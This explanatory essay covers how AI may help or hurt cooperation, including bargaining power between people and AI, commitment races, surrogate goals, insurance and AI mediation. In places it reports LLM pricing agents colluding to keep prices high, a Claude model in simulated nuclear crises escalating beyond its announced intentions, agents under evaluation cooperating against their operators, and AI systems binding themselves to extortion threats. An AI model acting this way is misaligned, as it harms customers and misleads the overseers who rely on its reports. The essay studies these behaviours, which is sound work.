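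Growth could make that much easier. If AI made resources fifty times as productive in human hands, people would need only 2% of them to be as well off as before. The 5% that keeps them working would then be the larger requirement, and exchange could work until θ reached 0.95. But at θ = 1, an AI that cared only about its own output would still lose something by leaving people even 2%, so growth alone would not give it a reason to do so. Mohseni accepts that, with such growth, an AI would not need to care about people as much to leave them enough, unless its own use for extra resources grew faster than theirs.

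Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee people a good deal, because an AI with strong bargaining power could pay them just enough to keep them working. Mohseni also considers a hypothetical path on which the AI's independence, its bargaining power, and the harm people would suffer if bargaining failed all rise together. On that path, people fall below their old standard of living when θ is only about 0.34. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that people could become worse off long before AI can do everything alone.

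### Leverage from threats, and who has it

People could also get a better deal if they were able to do damage. Suppose θ is 0.8 and people could destroy 15% of what the AI could produce at full productivity. Their leverage is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, just above the one-third they need. If the AI's potential output doubled while the damage people could do stayed the same, their leverage would fall to 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.275, which is below one-third. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein compares the extreme case to people stepping on ant-hills, since conflict harms the stronger side less as the gap in power grows.

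Even an AI that depended heavily on human work might not have to pay much for it. Suppose a data centre needs technicians and ten identical towns can supply them. If one town asks for more than it would get without a deal, another can undercut it, so none of them gains anything. Mohseni proves that this happens no matter how much the AI needs the work. The same logic helps explain why rulers who could hire foreign soldiers had to concede less to their own subjects, and why a union that controlled every port on a coast could get paid for accepting machines.

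Control over AI chips could therefore give a few people a lot of leverage and everyone else none. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the 5% of the population who control what the AI depends on stay better off than before AI until θ is about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people. The other 95% are already in trouble at θ = 0.5 unless the AI cares a lot about them. The gap comes from assuming that the 95% have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they matched the small group on both, they would also do well at θ = 0.5.

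Law and ownership might protect people who have no leverage of this kind. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do, if everyone accepted the same law. Pensioners are a large group that keeps its income after others have stopped needing its work, but they also vote, and they have children and former colleagues who expect to be old one day. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. If AI enforces the law, people are safe only if that AI respects their interests. If AI remains a tool, they depend on whoever controls it.

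This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the law can enforce itself, but it doesn't show that people will lose their property. Officials and AI systems could keep respecting property even when they would gain by taking it. Mohseni concludes that trade can't substitute for AI that is *aligned* with people, meaning AI that cares about what happens to them. One practical recommendation is to secure binding promises while people can still halt the move to more independent AI, as the dockworkers did when they settled while they could still close the ports.

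### Being left alone

A group that needs nothing from you also has less reason to harm you. Matthew Barnett makes this point about AI in *Consider Granting AIs Freedom* (2024), and history gives it some support. Governments that needed mass armies gave many men the vote, but they also forced millions of them to fight in the trenches. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. Being needed helps people only if they are free to refuse or can make coercion difficult.

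Mohseni agrees that an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people would leave them no worse off than before. Cooperation would end, as it did when Rose's dye became good enough, and Bill would be back to owning one blue cap. He would be worse off if Rose's dye works needed the land under his house and she could outbid him for it. People need food, land and energy, and an AI with open-ended goals could use any amount of land and energy.

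## When better promises and better information do harm

Many of the failures described so far happen because somebody can't make a believable promise or doesn't know enough about the other side. A rising state that could bind itself to its promises, for example, would give its rivals less reason to attack early. But better promises and better information can also do harm. A person who can bind themselves to keep a promise can also bind themselves to carry out a threat. Sellers who can watch each other closely can use this against their customers, and some agreements depend on nobody knowing too much.

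### Binding threats

Suppose Bill and Rose drive towards each other on a road with room for one car. Each would like the other to swerve, but a crash would be far worse for both than swerving. Game theorists call this *chicken*. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses these payoffs, with Rose's first:

| | Bill swerves | Bill drives on |
|---|---|---|
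| **Rose swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Rose drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In this game, Rose should drive on if Bill will swerve, and swerve if he won't. If each drives on 10% of the time, neither can do better by changing alone. They then crash in 1% of games, and each loses 0.1 on average.

Now suppose Rose can pull off her steering wheel and throw it out the window while Bill watches. She can no longer swerve, so he has to, and she gains 1. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain power by giving up the freedom to back down.

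Suppose Bill can throw out his steering wheel too, and each driver has to decide whether to do so before seeing what the other has done. Throwing out the wheel is worth it if the chance that the other driver does the same is below about 11%. If both do it 11% of the time, neither can do better by changing. But having this option leaves both worse off, because they now crash in about 2% of games and lose 0.2 each on average.

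The same ability can create a conflict where there was none. Suppose Rose threatens to destroy Bill's cap, which is worth 3 to him, unless he pays her 2. Destroying it would cost her 1 and gain her nothing, so he can ignore her. If she sets up a machine that will destroy the cap unless he pays, he does better to pay. But if he has already bound himself never to pay, the machine destroys the cap, and he loses 3 and she loses 1.

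Extortion can also depend on a promise. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that a hacker can demand payment. Hammond and colleagues point out that this works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the files once the victim pays. A technology that made everyone's promises believable would help such hackers as well as honest traders.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AI systems that judge actions only by their expected consequences might rush to bind themselves before their rivals do. Such a system would give in to a binding threat, however outrageous, whenever it expected resisting to turn out worse. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to threaten it first, and it would have a reason to bind itself against them before it had thought carefully about how.

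A race like this can end in disaster even if nobody is greedy. Suppose two systems each bind themselves to punish unfair demands, but one treats an equal split as fair and the other counts it as fair for the side that contributed more to get 60%. Each will see the other's reasonable offer as an unfair demand and punish it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a simpler example, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something. If checking takes time, both can do this before either finds out what the other has done.

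People can rarely commit themselves for life, but a developer could build a commitment into an AI system's code or training. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AI systems might bargain over computing power or legal settlements, and that others could verify a system's commitments using tools that examine its inner workings.

AI models already reason about such tactics. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games. Its actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at middling levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. A rival who had learned to trust its announcements early in a game would have been badly misled later. The simulations used only one older version of Claude, but they illustrate why a record of keeping small promises may be weak evidence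 that a large one will be kept.

Being able to see the other side's commitments has mixed effects. If Bill could see Rose's hand on her steering wheel, they would be less likely to both throw out their wheels by accident. But Clifton notes that Rose also has more reason to throw hers out if Bill can see her do it. Being able to predict the other side has mixed effects too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and others which found that letting agents simulate each other can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

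### How AI systems could bind themselves

Leskelä surveys possible commitment methods in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* and finds potentially serious weaknesses in all of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, published the survey.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Systems inspect each other's code or inner workings | Modern AI is very hard to interpret |
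| Shared arbitrator | Several systems build a more capable one to check their intentions | It would be expensive and might still misjudge them |
| Chain of trust | Two systems that can't check each other rely on a third that both trust | It depends on which systems happen to trust each other |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism acts when a set condition is met | It can't adapt to surprises |
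| Delegation | A system hands the decision to an agent with different goals | Others have to be able to verify those goals |
| Reputation | A system keeps its word so that others will deal with it later | Breaking its word may pay once the stakes are high enough |

Several of these methods need the other side's help, and Leskelä argues that this favours promises over threats. Someone who might gain from a deal has a reason to spend time verifying it, but the target of a threat can refuse to verify it. Human law is similarly selective, since a kidnapper can't get a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostage.

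Automatic devices are the exception, because the target can easily understand them and they suit destruction better than complicated trade. So if crude ways of binding AI systems arrive before sophisticated ones, they may help extortionists more than traders.

This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI systems that can bind themselves. Refusing to look is also a risky defence, because the person making the threat may have set up the device anyway. An automatic device can also act by mistake. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system, with no human able to intervene. Allowing a human to intervene could prevent such a mistake, but the threat may be convincing only if no human can.

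### Making conflict less destructive

Bill could try to make extortion unprofitable without refusing every demand. Suppose he and Rose can share 10, he thinks 5 each is fair, and she demands 6. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, has suggested that someone in Bill's position accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Rose's demand then earns her slightly less than 5 on average, so she gains nothing by making it. But if she sincerely believes that 6 is fair and won't ask for less, they both get nothing about one time in six.

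A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. It avoids the question of what is fair. One example is a *surrogate goal*, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016 and Tobias Baumann first published in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

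Suppose Rose threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bill's business unless he leaves the local market. Bill can tell his AI agent to care as much about stopping her from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. Rose can then threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat is just as likely to work. If Bill's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and he loses nothing.

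Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios. Simply explaining the goal in the prompt worked much worse than either training the model to treat both kinds of threat alike or using a three-step method. In the three-step method, the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method worked about as well as training and had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour.

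These results show that developers can give a model roughly the right behaviour, but not that an extortionist would believe it. Rose has to be confident that Bill's agent really cares about burnt money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well. To give her one, Bill could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats to run the adverts, but if Rose didn't know about the surrogate goal, this would make her more likely to run them.

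Two parties could also replace a fight with a simulation of one. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 40 on average to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker one. If they instead let a trusted simulator pick the winner with the same odds, those values rise to 60 and 40. Clifton describes this idea, which works only if the countries agree on the odds and the loser accepts the result. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) applies a related idea to a version of the game of chicken. The players announce moves instead of making them, and a binding agreement turns each pair of announcements into an outcome that is better for both players than the real moves.

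If conflict did less damage, the parties might demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. DiGiovanni therefore expects them to accept such a scheme only if it doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands. They might also insist on different schemes, which would give them something new to fight over. Developers could also rule out these schemes by accident. A strict rule against an AI changing its values without human approval is a sensible safety measure, but it could prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was available.

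These remedies are promising mainly because they don't require anyone to give up bargaining power. They are much less developed than the argument that commitment races are dangerous. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in it.

### Price-fixing without an agreement

Cooperation can succeed and still do harm, as when a cartel keeps prices high. The firms must keep one another from undercutting, and they can do so only if each expects the others to notice and respond.

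Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn to collude by trial and error. They put two pricing programs in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, couldn't communicate and weren't designed to collude, but they ended up earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over ordinary competitors. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. This response made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

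The programs priced much more competitively when they gave the future little weight or couldn't remember past prices, as we would expect from the basic condition for cooperation. But they took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to learn to collude, and few firms would tolerate that much experimenting.

Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, told to maximise long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and the researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a big difference to prices. Agents told that a lower price usually brings more sales charged less than agents only reminded to make a profit, though both groups still charged more than the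 competitive level.

The agents also wrote notes for themselves, some of which warned against starting a price war. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with such a warning, prices rose. A regulator who read the original instructions would have found nothing about price wars or cooperating with rivals.

Real sellers differ from one another more than these agents did. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and found that such differences can make high prices harder to sustain.

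| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether sellers buying their software from different companies protects customers. The study simulated markets with four sellers, using cheap models from four developers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices rose above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

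Mixing the models didn't reliably lower the sellers' profits. Profits were higher than the models' results on their own would suggest in markets that included Gemini, and lower in those that included Claude. Gemini tended to set a high price, and its rivals then charged slightly less and earned more. A law that punished whichever firm raised prices first could therefore miss the firms that profited most.

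What the agents can see also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents with a full record of their rivals' prices could keep prices high even when all the sellers offered identical goods. Hiding rivals' prices and replacing the full record with a summary brought prices down substantially. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. The direction makes sense, though, because seeing rivals' prices raises q, the chance of catching a cheat (here, a firm that offers customers a discount).

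These markets are all artificial, with few sellers and no new firms to undercut them. There is less evidence from real markets, but Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Those stations weren't using language models, but the study suggests the problem isn't limited to simulations. Competition law is hard to apply to such cases because it generally requires an agreement, and these sellers never made one.

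AI agents can also cooperate with each other against their operators' wishes, as agents under evaluation did in July 2026.

### Forecasts that destroy insurance

Suppose Bill and Rose each have 100, and they know that one of them will lose it all next year but not which. They agree to share the loss, so each will end up with 50. Then a perfect forecast shows that Bill will be the one to lose. Rose no longer has any reason to share, and Bill can't offer her anything in return. The total loss is still 100, but now he bears all of it.

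Both had reason to fear the forecast. Suppose the value they get from money rises with its square root, so each extra coin matters less than the last. An even chance of 100 coins or nothing is then worth the same to them as a certain 25. Beforehand, each would have paid up to 25 coins to prevent the forecast. Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described in 1971 how public information can leave everyone worse off by destroying opportunities to share risk.

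A binding contract signed before the forecast would solve the problem. Some life insurance works like this, with a price that stays fixed for decades even if the customer falls ill. But many policies last only a year, so the insurer can use whatever it has learned when it sets the next price.

A less accurate forecast does less damage. If there is an 80% chance that Bill is the one who will lose, he and Rose can still insure each other, with him paying 80 and her paying 20. This protects them from the remaining uncertainty, but Bill is no longer insured against being the riskier one. AI is likely to affect insurance this way, because even an excellent model can't predict most accidents years ahead. It will probably make insurance very expensive for some people long before it makes it impossible.

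Forecasts are much more useful when people can act on them. If Bill could prevent his loss for 10, the forecast would save 90. Before knowing whose loss it would predict, both would welcome a forecast if prevention cost less than about 83, even if the person it named had to pay the whole cost. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) found that American drivers who let a car insurer monitor them became about 30% safer while it did so. Drivers can change how gently they brake, unlike the genes they were born with.

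Governments have therefore banned some uses of information. Since 2008, American law has barred health insurers from using genetic test results to set prices, though the ban doesn't cover life or long-term care insurance. Since December 2012, insurers in the European Union haven't been allowed to use a customer's sex to set prices for new policies.

Such bans have a drawback when customers know more than the insurer. *Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster and colleagues, 2010) found that people who carried the mutation for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, were up to five times as likely as the general population to have long-term care insurance. If many high-risk people buy a policy, its price rises and low-risk people may drop it, which raises the price again.

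This spiral doesn't always happen. In 1993, New York stopped insurers from charging individuals and small employers more for health insurance because of age or illness. Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002) compared the state with Pennsylvania and Connecticut and found no evidence that the rule had caused coverage to collapse, though more people moved to plans that restricted their choice of doctors. Governments can keep healthy people in the market by subsidizing insurance or making it compulsory.

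AI makes some of these rules easier to get around. An insurer that can't ask about a disease might estimate the risk from a customer's shopping or movements. Rules that list the information insurers may use are harder to evade than rules that list what they may not use, because a list of forbidden information can't cover every substitute. Under the Affordable Care Act, for example, American insurers that sell health plans to individuals can vary the price only by age, location, tobacco use and family size. They can't legally use a better prediction of someone's health to charge that person more, though they might still use it to aim their advertising at healthy people.

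### Promoting only the helpful skills

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation and AI, hopes for *differential progress*. It wants research to advance skills that benefit people in many settings faster than skills that are equally useful for deception or coercion. Its course material, *Back-fire Risks*, acknowledges that it is unclear what this would look like in practice. Understanding what others think can help an AI cooperate with them or manipulate them. The ability to punish is useful to extortionists, but without it nothing would deter Bill and Rose from cheating. *Back-fire Risks* also says there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion.

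Sorting general skills into safe and dangerous ones is therefore probably a mistake. Researchers have a better chance with specific tools and rules. A surrogate goal makes a threat less harmful without making it more likely to succeed. A shared arbitrator could verify trade agreements but refuse to verify threats, just as courts enforce loans but not ransom demands. Regulators could limit what pricing software sees of rivals' prices while keeping those prices visible to shoppers.

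Each of these depends on someone being able to impose the restriction. AI systems that could verify each other's commitments directly wouldn't need an arbitrator, so an arbitrator couldn't stop extortion by refusing to help. The ability to predict what another person will accept also seems hard to restrict, because the same prediction could help a mediator find a deal that suits both Bill and Rose or help Rose work out the worst offer Bill would take.

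## Whether technology makes cooperation harder on balance

A list of harms can't show that AI will make cooperation harder overall. That conclusion needs an argument with at least four premises:

1. AI changes the conditions that cooperation depends on.
2. The harmful changes come sooner, or more cheaply, than the helpful ones.
3. Institutions adapt more slowly than the technology spreads.
4. The losses in the meantime are large or lasting.

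Whether technology makes cooperation harder on balance can depend on the kind of cooperation, because a remedy that works in a job market may do nothing for an arms treaty.

### Whether AI changes the conditions

The first premise is the easiest to defend. By spring 2024, a tailored proposal on Freelancer.com no longer showed who would do a job well, and in experiments people cooperated less when ChatGPT decided for their partner. But the premise can be true whether the changes are good or bad.

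Unlike earlier technologies such as the submarine and the printing press, an AI agent can accept an offer, break a promise or act as a go-between.

AI could also replace human labour in general, including the work of mediators, auditors and judges, which would make it much cheaper to settle disputes and check agreements. Anyone who expects AI to replace nearly all workers should therefore expect it to become a capable arbitrator, though not necessarily one that both sides trust.

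### Which changes come first

There is good reason to expect harmful uses of a new technology to spread first, because one party can cheat alone but cooperation takes at least two. A forger can start using a new tool alone, while a signed photo is of little use until camera makers, websites and viewers all adopt the signing system. Suppose each party independently has a 30% chance per year of adopting a new tool. After five years, a given party has an 83% chance of having it, but there is only a 16% chance that all ten members of a group do.

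However, some protective tools need only one adopter. For example, a bank can use AI to spot fraud without waiting for other banks to do the same. Some harmful schemes, such as cartels, need several participants. The benefits of a technology have also sometimes come before its harms. Printing gave Italian merchants an arithmetic textbook by 1478, almost forty years before Luther's protest.

People can also influence the order in which technologies arrive. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that when AI is improving quickly, even a small speed-up could put a protective tool into use before the danger it guards against arrives. Developers could collect the right training data, build tests that show whether a tool works, or give it more computing power. They can usually do this without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a harmful tool often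 requires a consensus. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the most obviously profitable tools could be sped up by only weeks or months, but others by years.

This plan is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how much difference it would make. The second premise probably holds for forgery but not for some other uses, and there is no good reason to treat it as a general law.

### How fast institutions adapt

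Twelve earlier cases give some idea of how long recovery can take.

| Technology | What it changed | What restored cooperation | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Shared facts between religious groups | Peace settlements and more reliable publishers | About 130 years after Luther's protest |
| Railways and telegraph in 1914 | Time to decide | Nothing before war began | Too late |
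| Submarines | Cost of obeying the rules | Nothing in either world war | Never |
| Poison gas | Gain from breaking the rules | Gas masks and fear of retaliation | About 25 years |
| Factory whaling ships | Chance of catching a cheat | Observers on board | 26 years after the convention |
| Nuclear weapons | Balance of power | Fear of retaliation, and a treaty with inspections | 23 years, and only in part |
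| Long-range missiles | Chance of catching a cheat | Spy satellites and recognisable silos | 8 years after the first proposal |
| Shipping containers | Dockworkers' leverage | Payment for accepting machines | 4 years |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Ability to tell weapons from civilian spacecraft | Nothing so far | 48 years and counting |
| Radio in Rwanda | What killers expected of each other | A rebel victory ended the genocide | About 100 days, and far longer for trust |
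| Mobile internet | Confidence in governments | Nothing clear, and some distrust was deserved | Unknown |
| Automated trading | Time to react | Automatic trading halts | About 5 weeks |

Cooperation at least partly recovered in seven of the twelve cases. It recovered fastest on stock exchanges and in docks, where one regulator or one union could make a rule for everybody. Rival states usually took much longer. If this pattern holds, websites and employers will adapt to AI fairly quickly, while governments that have to agree with each other will usually take much longer.

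The recovery times are rough because they depend on the starting point. Cooperation on whaling took 26 years to recover if counted from the 1946 convention, about 17 from when Norway first proposed observers, and 47 from the first modern factory ship in 1925. It is also hard to know what caused a recovery. For example, armies may have avoided gas in the Second World War partly because it was awkward to use in fast-moving battles.

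The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because people write more about disasters than about technologies that caused no trouble. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technologies seriously damaged cooperation, and historians wrote about 40 of those 50 but only 20 of the other 950. Two-thirds of the technologies in the histories would have done serious damage, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

Most of these technologies also made some kinds of cooperation easier. Containers weakened dockworkers but helped firms on different continents trade. Rockets carried the warheads that made arms control urgent, but they also launched the satellites that made it possible. Nobody has a common unit for adding up such effects, so we can't calculate a net result from the table.

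The list of twelve technologies also offers only limited reassurance about the worst outcomes. None of them permanently ended cooperation worldwide, but if each had carried a 22% risk of doing so, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did. People also could not have compiled the list if cooperation had ended.

History can still rule out some simple claims. Submarines show that institutions don't always catch up, and satellites show that military technology doesn't always make agreements harder. But we can't use these cases to estimate the odds for AI, which may move faster than any of them. If a disruptive technology arrived every 40 years and institutions took 20 years to adapt to each one, they would be adapting about half the time. If AI brought a new one every two years and institutions still took 20 years, they would be adapting to about ten at once. If AI also helped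 them adapt in two years, they would be adapting to about one at a time. The third premise depends on the ratio of adaptation time to the time between new technologies, and nobody knows what that ratio will be.

### Temporary and lasting losses

Even slow adaptation might not matter much if people could recover what they lost in the meantime. Most prices recovered within the hour after the flash crash, but the deaths in Rwanda and the Soviet fleets' killing of whales could not be undone.

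Cooperation can also fail to restart after the original problem has gone, because mutual defection is stable. Suppose a new way of cheating makes Bill and Rose stop swapping caps, and a good detector becomes available six months later. If they start again at once, each has lost 2 a month, or 12 in total. If each still expects the other to cheat, neither sends a cap, and the loss continues every month even though the detector works perfectly. It therefore matters whether the way of cheating or the detector comes first, even if both eventually arrive.

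The fourth premise looks weak for freelance jobs, where employers kept hiring and could switch to ratings. It is much stronger for war and for workers who lose their bargaining power before they get anything in return.

### Ratings that let strangers trade

Online marketplaces are one technology that helped strangers cooperate. When the auction site eBay opened in September 1995, a buyer usually had to send money to someone they had never met and might never deal with again. The seller could keep the money and send nothing. In February 1996, eBay began letting buyers and sellers rate each other. One buyer's bad experience could then put off thousands of later buyers, so a seller who cheated could lose future sales even if no buyer ever bought from them twice.

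*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured the value of a seller's good record. John Swanson, an established dealer, prepared matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under a new name with little or no record. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name.

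On a $15 item, that is only about $1.20. Suppose a seller could gain $12 by keeping the buyer's money and sending nothing, but a bad rating would force her to start again under a new name. She would need to expect more than ten future sales for honesty to pay. At the time, only about half of buyers left ratings, which raises the figure to about 20. Ratings therefore do much more to restrain a regular dealer than someone clearing out an attic.

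In a second experiment, one or two negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay a new seller. Buyers may already have been wary of all new sellers, or they may have looked only at the overall score. Both experiments used one dealer's cheap postcards, so the figures could be quite different for more expensive goods such as laptops.

Sellers on eBay could also punish a buyer's bad rating with one of their own, so many unhappy buyers kept quiet. eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings only in 2008, twelve years after ratings began. Even then, the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that the typical seller had a 100% positive record, while buyers complained to customer service three times as often as they left negative ratings. Strangers still traded on a huge scale, which suggests that even poor information can support a lot of cooperation.

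AI now makes ratings easier to fake. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a website where customers rate companies. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a real transaction, with unverified ones in the week after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. Unverified reviews became more negative, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models drove this change more than price cuts did.

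Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that firms use AI to attack their rivals. An attack can take little effort. A firm with 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars falls below 4 after 17 one-star reviews, and a firm with ten reviews and the same average does so after two. However, the measured effect was modest, and nobody observed who wrote the reviews. Some of the extra complaints could have come from real customers who found them easier to write. Trustpilot also removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and it may be better at catching firms that praise themselves than firms that attack rivals.

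Reading the reviews more carefully probably won't help. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that language models were as bad as people at spotting AI-written fakes, and that people overestimated their ability to do so. Requiring proof of purchase works better because it makes fake reviews cost money again, though a determined rival can still buy a cheap product to attack it.

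### The case for optimism

Optimists can accept that AI helps cheats and still think it will help honest people more. Many good deals never happen because finding a partner, agreeing on terms, checking that the other side complies and settling disputes all take skilled people's time. AI could do much of this work very cheaply, and firms would buy it without any encouragement. The benefits would be spread over millions of small deals that nobody attempts today, so they would attract much less attention than a forged video. Better cooperation would also help people deal with AI's dangers, because developers who could check that their rivals were being careful would have less reason to race.

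*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how such tools might work. The easiest to build is a mediator for groups. It would interview between 3 and 300 people privately, map where they agree and disagree, and look up missing facts. Then it would propose a statement or a next step, let people object, and revise the proposal until most of them could accept it.

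Negotiation would need more trust. Each side would have an AI delegate that learned what its user wanted and asked questions when unsure. The delegates would share their users' secrets with a neutral mediator, which would not pass them on to the other side. Suppose Bill would sell a cap for 40 or more and Rose would pay up to 60. If he pretends that his minimum is 65 and she pretends that her maximum is 35, they will probably give up. A mediator that knew both real limits could suggest 50.

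But if the mediator always splits the difference, Rose can get the cap for 45 by claiming that her maximum is 50. If Bill also exaggerates and claims a minimum of 55, they again fail to make a deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining system can fully solve this problem when both limits are private and no outsider pays a subsidy. If each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible system makes a deal only when the buyer's maximum is at least 25 above the seller's minimum. It captures 84% of the possible gains but makes only 56% of the worthwhile deals, and it would miss Rose and Bill's. A smarter AI can't do better unless it can learn what people really want some other way.

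An AI arbitrator could make promises between strangers enforceable. Before signing, both sides would confirm its interpretation of the contract. In a dispute, it would collect the relevant records, question each side, consider the case from several points of view and publish its reasons. It could then release money the parties had deposited in advance. Either side could pay a small fee for the AI to reconsider its decision, or a larger fee for a human to review it.

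With a deposit, Bill and Rose wouldn't need to meet again to cooperate. If cheating gains Rose 2 and the arbitrator catches half of all cheats, a deposit of 4 is enough to deter her. Even if the arbitrator also wrongly took the deposits of 5% of honest people, honest people would lose an average of only 0.2 per deal, much less than the 2 they gain from cooperating. Finding out what happened is the difficult part. Forethought says that current systems can't yet handle conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, so it suggests starting with disputes that are entirely online.

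The most valuable tool, an AI auditor, may also be the hardest to build. Two organisations could jointly hire one and agree on a few questions for it to answer. It would examine all of one organisation's data and report its answers, along with whether the data was sufficient to reach them. The operators would then delete the data from the auditor's servers. This could ease the problem that makes so many arms control agreements impossible, because inspectors would learn only whether the other side was complying. But the auditor would have to recognise fake records, and both sides would have to be certain that the machine ran the agreed program and kept no copy of the data. Forethought thinks today's technology isn't secure enough for such high stakes.

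### Early trials

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used those rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments.

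Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals but other participants with some training and the chance to earn a bonus, so this is a fairly weak test of the AI. Opinions within groups also moved closer together. In the first main set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase when people only read each other's opinions.

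Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, but the system gave their views a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, so it didn't simply side with the majority. Everyone in a group also saw the same winning statement, which could help create common knowledge, unlike a private conversation with a chatbot. But views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the method mattered more than whether an AI or a person carried it out. The system also didn't check facts, so a misinformed group could have agreed on something false.

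People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, as they would have to in a bargain. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports an objection by Volpe that a system built to produce consensus may get in the way of real deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that an AI mediator could instead set out exactly where a group disagrees, as a starting point for a vote or a negotiation.

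Hale and Gratch (2026) ran a newer trial with an angrier dispute in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They had 164 people play a seller whose customer wanted a refund for a basketball shirt. Each side had also left the other a bad review. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator and some had no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes that ended without a deal |
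|---|---|
| AI | 47% |
| None | 54% |
| Untrained human | 58% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The AI did calm the sellers, whose messages became less negative after it stepped in, which didn't clearly happen with human mediators. It also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. But the customer was always an AI, so the trial can't show whether two angry people would react the same way. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI that prepares people for mediation, but its two studies had only 38 and 22 participants and relied on what they said about themselves immediately afterwards.

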